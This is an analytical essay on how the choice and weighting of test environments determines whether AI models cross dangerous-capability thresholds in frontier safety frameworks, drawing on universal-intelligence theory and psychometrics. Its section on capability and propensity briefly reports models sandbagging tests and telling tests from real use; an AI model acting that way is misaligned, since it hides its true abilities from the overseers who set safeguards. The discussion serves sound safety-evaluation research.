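# How the Choice of Environments Shapes Dangerous-Capability Thresholds for AI

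## Capability thresholds, triggers and the idea of generality

In AI safety policy, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the risk from an AI model calls for stronger protective measures. Developers of the most capable models publish these thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. The thresholds cover abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research so much that safeguards can't keep up. Whether a model has one of these abilities depends partly on the circumstances in which it works, which are easy to overlook when a policy states the ability in a single sentence.

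### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model can do X, protections Y must already be in place, and the developer will withhold the model or pause its development until they are. In practice, a developer names a capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model has it.

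In Karnofsky's worked example, the ability is giving advice good enough that a malicious person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even store it.

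If-then commitments are attractive partly for political reasons. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year and someone who expects them never can accept the same commitment, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond running the tests, with no extra burden for models that lack the ability. But they can still disagree about whether a given model satisfies the "if", and most of the difficulty lies in settling that.

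### The first policies and their spread

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework on 19 September 2023, drawing on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

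OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a framework that graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that scored high or lower. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May. That version set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but Google DeepMind did not at first specify the safeguards for each level.

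That same month, sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks (second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had assessed twelve of them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still recorded no framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and its reviewers urged the French developer Mistral to publish a full one.

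These documents may not bind companies firmly. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They acknowledge that the standard is severe for such a young field, but they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the severity of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, up to 3.4. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky acknowledged that version 3.0 moved away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic had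 always been free to revise the policy.

### Thresholds and triggers

Suppose a town's riverside streets flood when the river rises above four metres at the bridge. That level is the threshold, the point at which the harm begins. The council has to act before then, so it closes the flood gates when a gauge upstream reads three metres. That reading is the trigger. The council can be right about the threshold and still have a bad trigger. If rain falls on a tributary that joins the river below the gauge, the streets can flood while the gauge reads two metres.

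For AI models, the threshold is the ability that matters, and the trigger is the observable finding or event that obliges someone to act. A trigger can be a test score, an expert judgement, a forecast or the amount of computing power used in training. From the start, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds critical capability levels and used a set of "early warning evaluations", each with a defined pass mark, as the trigger.

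In 2023, Anthropic quantified the gap between a test's alarm and the level of concern. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in technique. It aimed to set the tests to raise the alarm at about one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. A model just below that point could then reach at most four-sixths of the dangerous level before the next test. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, with a sixfold margin, which leaves no slack if the margin is exactly that size. Both calculations rely on two unsafe assumptions, that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute and that the developer knows roughly where on that scale the danger lies. If a test raised the alarm before the next level's safeguards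 were ready, Anthropic was to pause training and work out whether the test had been set too cautiously or the model really was close to the dangerous level.

The Carnegie Endowment essay describes an experiment that would measure the threshold directly. Reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise would receive basic equipment, a moderate budget and instructions to produce and release a weapon. Some would have the AI model, and a control group would not. Nobody can run this experiment. Testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use harmless organisms, but these are still slow and expensive, and testers mostly fall back on something like a set of questions about biology and chemistry. Such questions are strictly easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, but one that does well might be close to the threshold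 or far from it.

That asymmetry explains a rule Anthropic (2024) adopted when it rewrote its policy. If the company could not make a convincing case that a model was well short of a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The safeguards can therefore take effect without anyone demonstrating the dangerous ability.

Sometimes a threshold and its trigger are the same thing. In 2023, for example, Anthropic defined early signs of self-replication as a 50% success rate on a particular list of tasks. Such a concrete definition makes the promise easy to check, but any mistake in choosing the tasks also makes the threshold wrong.

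### Environments and the effort behind a test

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions make up the environment, which is everything the system acts in during a task, including the problem, the tools, the targets, other people and software agents, and the time and money available. For example, a security exercise that gives a model two hours to find a hidden file on an undefended practice server is a different environment from a company's live network with a security team on duty, even if both have the same software flaw.

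A test normally covers many environments and reports an average, which depends on how much weight each environment gets. An environment distribution is a set of environments with a weight on each. For example, suppose a hypothetical model breaks into 90% of poorly defended networks and 10% of well-defended ones. If the poorly defended networks get 80% of the weight, the model's average success rate is 74%. If the weights are reversed, the same model's rate is 26%.

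The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They can write better instructions, train the model further on the task (fine-tuning), or build a better harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and retries. Developers have set different limits on this effort. Anthropic in 2023 counted whatever a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training. Google DeepMind counted abilities that would result from any "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and surrounding software, and OpenAI promised to test a "worst known case" model adapted for the misuse in question. An outsider could turn only Anthropic's limit into a budget. None of the three yields a true upper limit on what a model can do, and Anthropic conceded in the same document that nobody could yet establish one for models of this kind.

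### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can achieve in given environments when it is trying and is well equipped, while propensity is what it tends to do. The two can differ because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may be able to provide a good deal of information about pathogens but refuse to do so.

Capability thresholds mostly concern a model's knowledge rather than its refusals. Anthropic explained in 2023 that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its refusal training for less than 1% of the training cost, so refusals do little to reduce the danger of a theft. Refusals matter much more when the model stays on the developer's own servers, so Anthropic planned a separate test in which experts would attack the model with all safeguards switched on. OpenAI made the same distinction by scoring models before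 and after mitigation.

Propensity still affects capability tests, because a model can underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. A low score might then reflect unwillingness rather than inability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss. When the feared harm comes from a model acting against its developer's wishes, with no human attacker, the model's propensities contribute to the danger, and a capability threshold can cover only part of it.

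### Threat models and generality

Because results depend so heavily on environments, safety policies need a way to decide which ones count. They use a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and against which defences. In 2024, Anthropic required itself to map the most likely and most consequential combinations of actor, attack route, obstacle a model might remove, and type of harm. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "high" level in 2023 also covered helping an expert develop a novel threat. A trial with undergraduates is therefore directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold but barely relevant to the part of OpenAI's that concerns experts.

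A policy might avoid these problems by setting its threshold at some overall level of ability instead of testing particular tasks, assuming that the dangerous skills would arrive together. This approach relies on the idea of generality, which is how evenly a system's capability extends across a stated range of environments. A chess program plays better than any human but can do nothing else, and Anthropic put such programs at the lowest of its safety levels, among systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. Models that write, program and reason about chemistry are clearly more general.

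This idea has some merit, because a model that is good at many things is more likely to be good at a dangerous one. But someone still has to choose the range, and formal measures of generality do not specify it. Abilities also do not all improve together. Bengio and colleagues described the leading systems of early 2026 as "jagged", excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. In 2023, OpenAI had already tied its obligations to a rise in any single risk category, reasoning that different abilities need not improve at the same rate.

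### The missing half of "the model can do X"

A claim that a model can do X is incomplete unless it specifies where, with what tools, against whom and at what cost. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. The range of targets, the lack of human help and the low price make this far more alarming than the bare statement that a model can find software flaws. However, the account does not show how well such attacks would work against an organisation that was watching for them.

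A model's safety level can also change because of developments outside the model. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic noted that a model might start at the third safety level and later drop to the second because biological or cyber defences had improved, or because the dangerous information had become easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic excluded rival companies' models when judging what was available elsewhere, since each developer could otherwise excuse itself by pointing to the others. Excluding them was a defensible judgement about what to compare the model against, but test results could not have settled it.

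So far developers have made most of these choices themselves. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a designated officer had the final word on whether a model was safely below a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often state thresholds in words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. A developer with that much latitude can change whether a model crosses a threshold by changing only the tests. This leaves open who should choose the environments and by what standard.

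## Why a measure of generality depends on the environments chosen

A measure that covered all environments in some principled way would remove the need to choose among them. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure, intended to place humans, dogs, chess programs and machines not yet built on one scale. Their formula covers a vast range of environments, but it still has to weight them, and later work showed that the scores depend heavily on those weights.

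### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced a large collection of informal definitions to one phrase: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then gave each part of the phrase a mathematical form. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The environment also fixes the goal, because it determines what earns a reward. In chess, for example, the observation is the position on the board and the reward comes with winning. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

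Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments, each written μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter use only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. They include every such environment that a computer program can describe, of which there are infinitely many.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They can't weight all environments equally, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because no short program can print it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose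 shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth.

They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments carry most of the weight.

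The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that just records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so any practical test would have to approximate the score from a sample of environments.

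### What invariance guarantees

Legg and Hutter meant the measure to be free of human bias. The result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on how many logic puzzles, word problems and visual tasks its designers include, and those choices reflect their culture and theories. Computation looked like a better foundation because every model of it proposed so far has turned out to have the same power, which suggests that the idea doesn't belong to any one culture or species.

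But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. A task that takes one instruction on one universal machine might take thousands on another. A property of Kolmogorov complexity called invariance partly limits this dependence. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. If that program is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to the complexity of anything.

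For long strings this is a strong guarantee, because a few hundred extra bits hardly matter to a string with a complexity of a billion. It is much weaker for Υ, where complexity appears in an exponent. Adding up to c bits to an environment's shortest program can divide the environment's weight by up to 2^c, and a switch in the other direction can multiply it by a similar factor. With a one-bit translator in each direction, any score could halve or double. An agent that scored 0.5 on the old machine could then score as little as 0.25 on the new one, and an agent that scored 0.3 could score as much as 0.6. With ten bits the factor is 1,024, which rules out very little for scores between 0 and 1. Invariance ensures that no environment's weight falls to zero, but it doesn't preserve the order of the agents.

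Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, although they described the measure as objective in the same list of properties. They reasonably expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but they had no proof. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity.

### Reference machines that decide the ranking

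*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) showed that a bad choice of universal machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment and any margin, however small, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score is within that margin of half its value in that environment.

Suppose the favoured environment is chess. One can build a machine that produces chess when it reads the one-bit program "1", which gives chess a complexity of one bit and a weight of one half. On this machine, every program that begins with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, runs forever without producing anything. Any program that begins with n + 1 zeros runs as it would on an ordinary machine. The new machine can still produce every environment, so it is universal, but all the environments other than chess share a total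 weight of at most 2^(−n), which is less than 0.001 when n = 10.

On this machine Deep Blue is close to the top of the scale. If its value in chess is 0.98, it scores at least 0.49, and no agent can score much above 0.5. Although the formula is the same, the crude learning program, which outscored Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's account, now scores almost nothing unless it is good at chess.

Leike and Hutter (2015) extended the result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proving that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero while the best possible score stays close to 1. For example, one can construct an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most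 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

They also proved the reverse, that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI itself can behave stupidly if it is built around a badly chosen machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version that expects zero reward forever if it departs from a particular policy. As long as it expects reasonably good rewards from that policy, this AIXI never tries anything else, so it never learns that its expectation is wrong. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

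Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose them. But excluding them requires an account of what makes a machine natural, and nobody had a satisfactory one. One attempt scored machines by how easily they imitate one another and looked for a stable set of probabilities, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone must then choose the standard. Contrived machines can also have short translators. A dogmatic machine with a margin of 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run the programs of the ordinary machine it was built from.

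Later work has improved the agent, AIXI, but not the score, Υ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that adding exploration can alleviate this. An agent that explores more can recover from poor initial assumptions. But exploration doesn't change the weights in Υ, so changing the reference machine can still reverse the ranking of two agents.

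Universal intelligence can miss dangerous abilities even when the reference machine isn't rigged. Hibbard pointed out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. A company's computer network, with its software, staff and defences, would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe on any machine that didn't have it built in. Its weight would then be below 2^(−100), or less than one part in 10^30, so a system could learn to break into that network without any visible change in its score.

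Hibbard also questioned the use of Occam's razor. Preferring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, because a simple explanation is more likely to be right. But in an intelligence test the programs are questions, and longer ones are often harder, so there is a case for giving them more weight. This is possible throughout a finite set of environments, but in an infinite set the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

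### No free lunch and equal weights

A finite set of environments can be given equal weights, which may look like the neutral choice. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, show that every algorithm performs equally well when its performance is averaged with equal weights over all possible problems of a certain kind.

Suppose a system has to predict three coin flips, one at a time, and each of the eight possible sequences gets the same weight. Every system is right 1.5 times on average, whether it always predicts heads, predicts a repeat of the previous flip, or uses any other strategy. After two heads, the sequences "heads, heads, heads" and "heads, heads, tails" have the same weight, so the first two flips contain no information about the third.

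The extended version of the paper, Hibbard (2008), proves a similar result for agents that act as well as predict. It considers finite environments that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 at a particular moment, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0. Because no state recurs, the agent has seen the same things in both up to that moment and can't tell them apart. Across all these environments, every agent therefore gets the average reward. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a superintelligence and a random-number generator both score 0.5.

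As AISafety.info explains, these theorems hold only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. Some people have taken them to show that general intelligence is impossible, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who cited them in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the standard answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorems assume that every sequence is equally likely, and someone who held that assumption would see a coin land heads a thousand times and still give even odds on the next flip. The actual world has regularities that systems can learn.

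Yudkowsky illustrated the alternative with three predictors. The first always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. The second, a rule from the mathematician Laplace, estimates the bias from the flips so far. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a one-in-six chance. Within a couple of hundred flips it nearly matches the first predictor on the 73% coin, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. The third, a human, does better still by spotting repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule treats as a coin with a one-third chance of heads. In a structured world, each of these predictors is clearly more general than the last.

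This seems right to me as a rebuttal of the strong claim, but it relies on a choice of environments.

Yudkowsky orders the predictors by how well they perform in the kinds of environment the real world tends to produce. Much evidence supports that choice, and it is enough to distinguish Laplace's rule from a fixed guess. But he claimed only an informal ordering of large steps, and the systems that a safety policy has to compare may differ by much less.

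### Two systems and one threshold

Suppose a policy applies to any system with an average score of at least 0.6 across three environments. System A is excellent in the first environment and weak in the other two. System B is mediocre in the first and fairly good in the other two.

| System | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Average with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
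|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second changes which system exceeds the threshold, from A to B, even though neither system has changed and no measurement was wrong.

Each system scores the same in environment 2 as in environment 3, so its average depends only on w, the weight on environment 1. A's average is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.7 − 0.2w. Both averages are 0.6 when w = 0.5. The policy covers only A when w is above 0.5 and only B when w is below 0.5.

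Giving every environment equal weight is still a choice of weights. With a third of the weight on each environment, A scores 0.5 and B about 0.63, so the policy applies to B. Now suppose the testers split environment 1 into four slightly different versions, on which each system scores the same as before. There are now six environments, and the four versions get two-thirds of the total weight. A's average rises to 0.7 and B's falls to about 0.57, so the policy applies to A instead. In any unweighted average, the weight on each kind of test depends on how many tests of that kind are included.

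### Relative does not mean empty

It would be a mistake to call generality an illusion just because a small, specialised program can solve some problems that defeat a far more powerful mind. For example, a program that stores a secret string can report it, while a superintelligence may be unable to work out the string from its scrambled form. So no intelligence is perfectly general, and there is only a continuum of systems that solve more and more problems. But as Yudkowsky warned in GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, it doesn't follow that there is nothing remarkable about humans learning a far wider variety of things than chimpanzees do.

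That last step doesn't follow. Humans build dams, prove theorems and send probes to other planets without having evolved a separate instinct for each. Yudkowsky's explanation is that tasks which look different share much of the same mental work. A system that can drive blue cars, for example, can almost certainly drive red ones. But he also recognised that this overlap has limits, since programs became superhuman at Go while being able to do little else. How close one ability is to another is a factual question, and it matters for safety policy because the answer determines whether a good score in one environment is evidence about performance in another.

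Even people who are confident that generality is real can't yet measure it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers yes. It points out that a variant of the method that first mastered Go went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari games, so it was clearly more general than Deep Blue. But it concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and no way to quantify challenges and environments that would turn the idea into a formal definition.

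Chollet's later definition, from 2019, is more careful. As quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), it measures intelligence by "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". It takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. On this view, a system that picks up a new game in ten minutes is more intelligent than one that needs a million practice games to reach the same standard. The definition explicitly makes intelligence relative to a scope, so someone still has to choose the scope and decide how much each task within it counts.

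### The dispute over whether humans are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that humans are good at some physical tasks and very good at dealing with one another, but that computers easily beat them at chess and many animals outdo them at other tasks. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said we don't notice these limits because we are general across the problems we can imagine, and there are many we can't imagine.

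Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that in principle, given enough time, memory and data, a brain's architecture could learn anything computable, as a Turing machine can. He also found it more telling that humans invented chess, science and the 747 than that they play chess imperfectly.

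In February 2026, LeCun, Goldfeder and two co-authors replied that even if brains approximate Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. The four proposed that AI research instead aim for systems that can quickly adapt to outperform humans at anything humans do, and that can also learn useful tasks humans can't do.

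Much of this disagreement is about which problems to count and what resources to allow. Hassabis allows unlimited time and memory, which no attacker or laboratory has. Goldfeder and colleagues count all possible functions, most of which have no pattern to learn and no bearing on what people care about. Both sides could be right under their own assumptions, but a regulator would learn little from either about whether a particular model can design a pathogen.

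There is also a factual disagreement about whether specialists will keep beating generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on predicting protein shapes, and to cases where training on several tasks at once made a system worse. The method that was extended from Go to chess is evidence for generalists, though Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that such methods still exploit structure the games share.

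Their proposal also brings back the problem of how to weight tasks. Of the tasks humans cannot do, they count only those with "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, but they leave others to define utility. They call that choice largely orthogonal to their argument. A safety threshold depends almost entirely on it, because one system can adapt faster on some tasks and a second system on others, and which one ranks higher then depends on how much each task counts.

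### Comparisons that need no weights

Some comparisons hold whatever the weights. If one system does at least as well as another in every relevant environment, and better in at least one, it dominates the other. Suppose system C scores 0.95, 0.8 and 0.75 in the three environments above. It scores higher than both A and B in all three, so no set of weights can rank it below either of them. The ranking of A and B does depend on the weights, because each scores higher than the other in at least one environment.

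Whether one policy dominates another depends on which environments count as relevant. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. Whenever two policies behave differently, one can construct an environment that gives reward forever after the first policy's choice and never after the second's. Dominance is possible only if such environments are excluded. Dominance also depends on how finely the testers divide the remaining environments. If they count "company networks" as a single environment, its score is an average over many networks with implicit weights.

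Dominance determines which of two systems ranks higher, but not whether either reaches a threshold. Suppose system D scores 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4. D dominates A, yet its average is about 0.79 with the first set of weights and 0.51 with the second, so it reaches 0.6 only with the first. C reaches 0.6 under any weights because its lowest score is 0.75, and a system that scored below 0.6 in all three environments would always fall short. The result depends on the weights when a system scores above 0.6 in some environments and below it in others.

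A policy doesn't always need exact weights. If everyone agrees that environment 1 deserves more than half the total weight, A ranks above B and crosses the threshold. Sorting tasks by difficulty can make the comparison more orderly, but it doesn't determine which kinds of task to include. For catastrophic risk, the weights should reflect how much harm success in each environment could cause.

A policy can also avoid averaging by setting a threshold for each environment, much as OpenAI did in 2023 when it tied its obligations to a rise in any single risk category. With a threshold of 0.6 in each, A crosses it in the first environment and B in the other two, so both trigger the policy. The people writing the policy still have to decide which environments to list and whether 0.6 is equally serious in all of them.

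## What psychometrics offers: general factors, item difficulty and pass marks

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests. A test contains a small sample of tasks, so psychometricians have long had to work out what a score means for tasks outside it. AI testers now face the same problem. AI researchers have borrowed several psychometric tools, but psychologists designed them for people, and some of the tools' assumptions fail for AI models.

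### What Spearman's g describes

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying factor, g, for general intelligence. Psychologists estimate g with factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. In a simple version, the first component is the weighted combination of tests that captures as much as possible of the variance among test-takers' scores. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, this component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. With four tests, that is 62.5% if r is 0.5 and 25% if r is 0, which is no more than a single test accounts for by itself.

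Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for humans at 40–60%. Independently built sets of tests yield almost the same g, and g predicts educational attainment and job performance, so the regularity is real. Psychologists still dispute its cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, but the correlations could also arise if each test drew on many small processes and shared some of them with other tests.

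Either way, g summarises differences among the people tested. Almost every adult can recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle, an ability that programmers long struggled to give computers. A test of this ability would add almost nothing to g, because almost everyone would get full marks.

A high g score also does not show that a person's abilities are broad. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. The averages do not show this difference, and a g score may not either.

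The pattern across people may not describe how one person's mind is organised. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, 101 young adults each performed nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The g factor was much less prominent in the changes in one person's scores over time than in the differences between people, and the structure of those changes varied from person to person.

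### Replacing people with models

Language models show a strong general factor too. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one that accounted for 66% of the variance in test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five. These figures are higher than those for humans, but Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human battery.

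Another reason for caution is that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Similarly, if a school tested children aged five to fifteen in reading, arithmetic and the long jump, older children would do better at all three, and the scores would correlate even though jumping doesn't help anyone read. Further reasons for caution are that models train on overlapping internet text and that developers optimise them for known benchmarks.

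The factors researchers find depend on which models they include. The ADeLe Team, whose own method starts from the demands of each task, notes that one study found three factors in language models, another found one and a third found two. If nearly all models in a sample share an ability, or nearly all lack it, factor analysis won't detect it. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer links the fall to models specialised in reasoning, but the two groups contained only eight and four models, so this is weak evidence at most. A strong factor among past models shows that their scores rose together, but it gives little assurance about a new model trained heavily on, say, virology.

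Comparing models with people also raises the problem of measurement invariance. A test is measurement invariant if two test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the score, w the trait and v the group. A maths question about cricket scores violates this condition if children who don't know cricket do worse on it than children who are equally good at maths and know the game.

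Most of the evidence on models concerns personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

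These results don't show that a chemistry exam stops working when a model takes it, but abilities that go together in humans can also be separate in models. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models. A person who passes an advanced chemistry exam has usually spent time in a laboratory, so examiners can infer some practical skill from the written answers. A model may have learned the same answers from text alone, so if it reaches the human pass mark, testers still need separate evidence of practical skill.

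### Item response theory

A raw score mixes up the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory separates them by modelling the chance of success on each question, or item:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a test-taker has an ability of 2 and the items have a discrimination of 1, the chance of success is 73% on an item of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. If the discrimination is 3 instead, the chances are 95% and 5%.

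Once examiners know how hard each question is, they can compare people who answered different questions. This would be useful for dangerous-capability tests, because testers have to replace tasks as models master them. A test also needs items of graded difficulty, because if every task is very hard, a model far below the threshold and one just below it may both score zero.

However, the difficulty values usually come from the test-takers' own results, so they are unreliable if the sample is small or unrepresentative. An exam board can try out a question on thousands of pupils, but a developer testing a secret set of weapons-related tasks may have only a handful of models, most of them its own and closely related. The basic formula also assumes that one number captures the relevant ability and that the test-taker is trying to do well, which a sandbagging model is not.

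### One scale from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar model to combine many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which researchers also use to track the pace of AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models have taken all the benchmarks, but those that took several link the others. If an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one and a third model took both, the third model's results help place the other two on the same scale.

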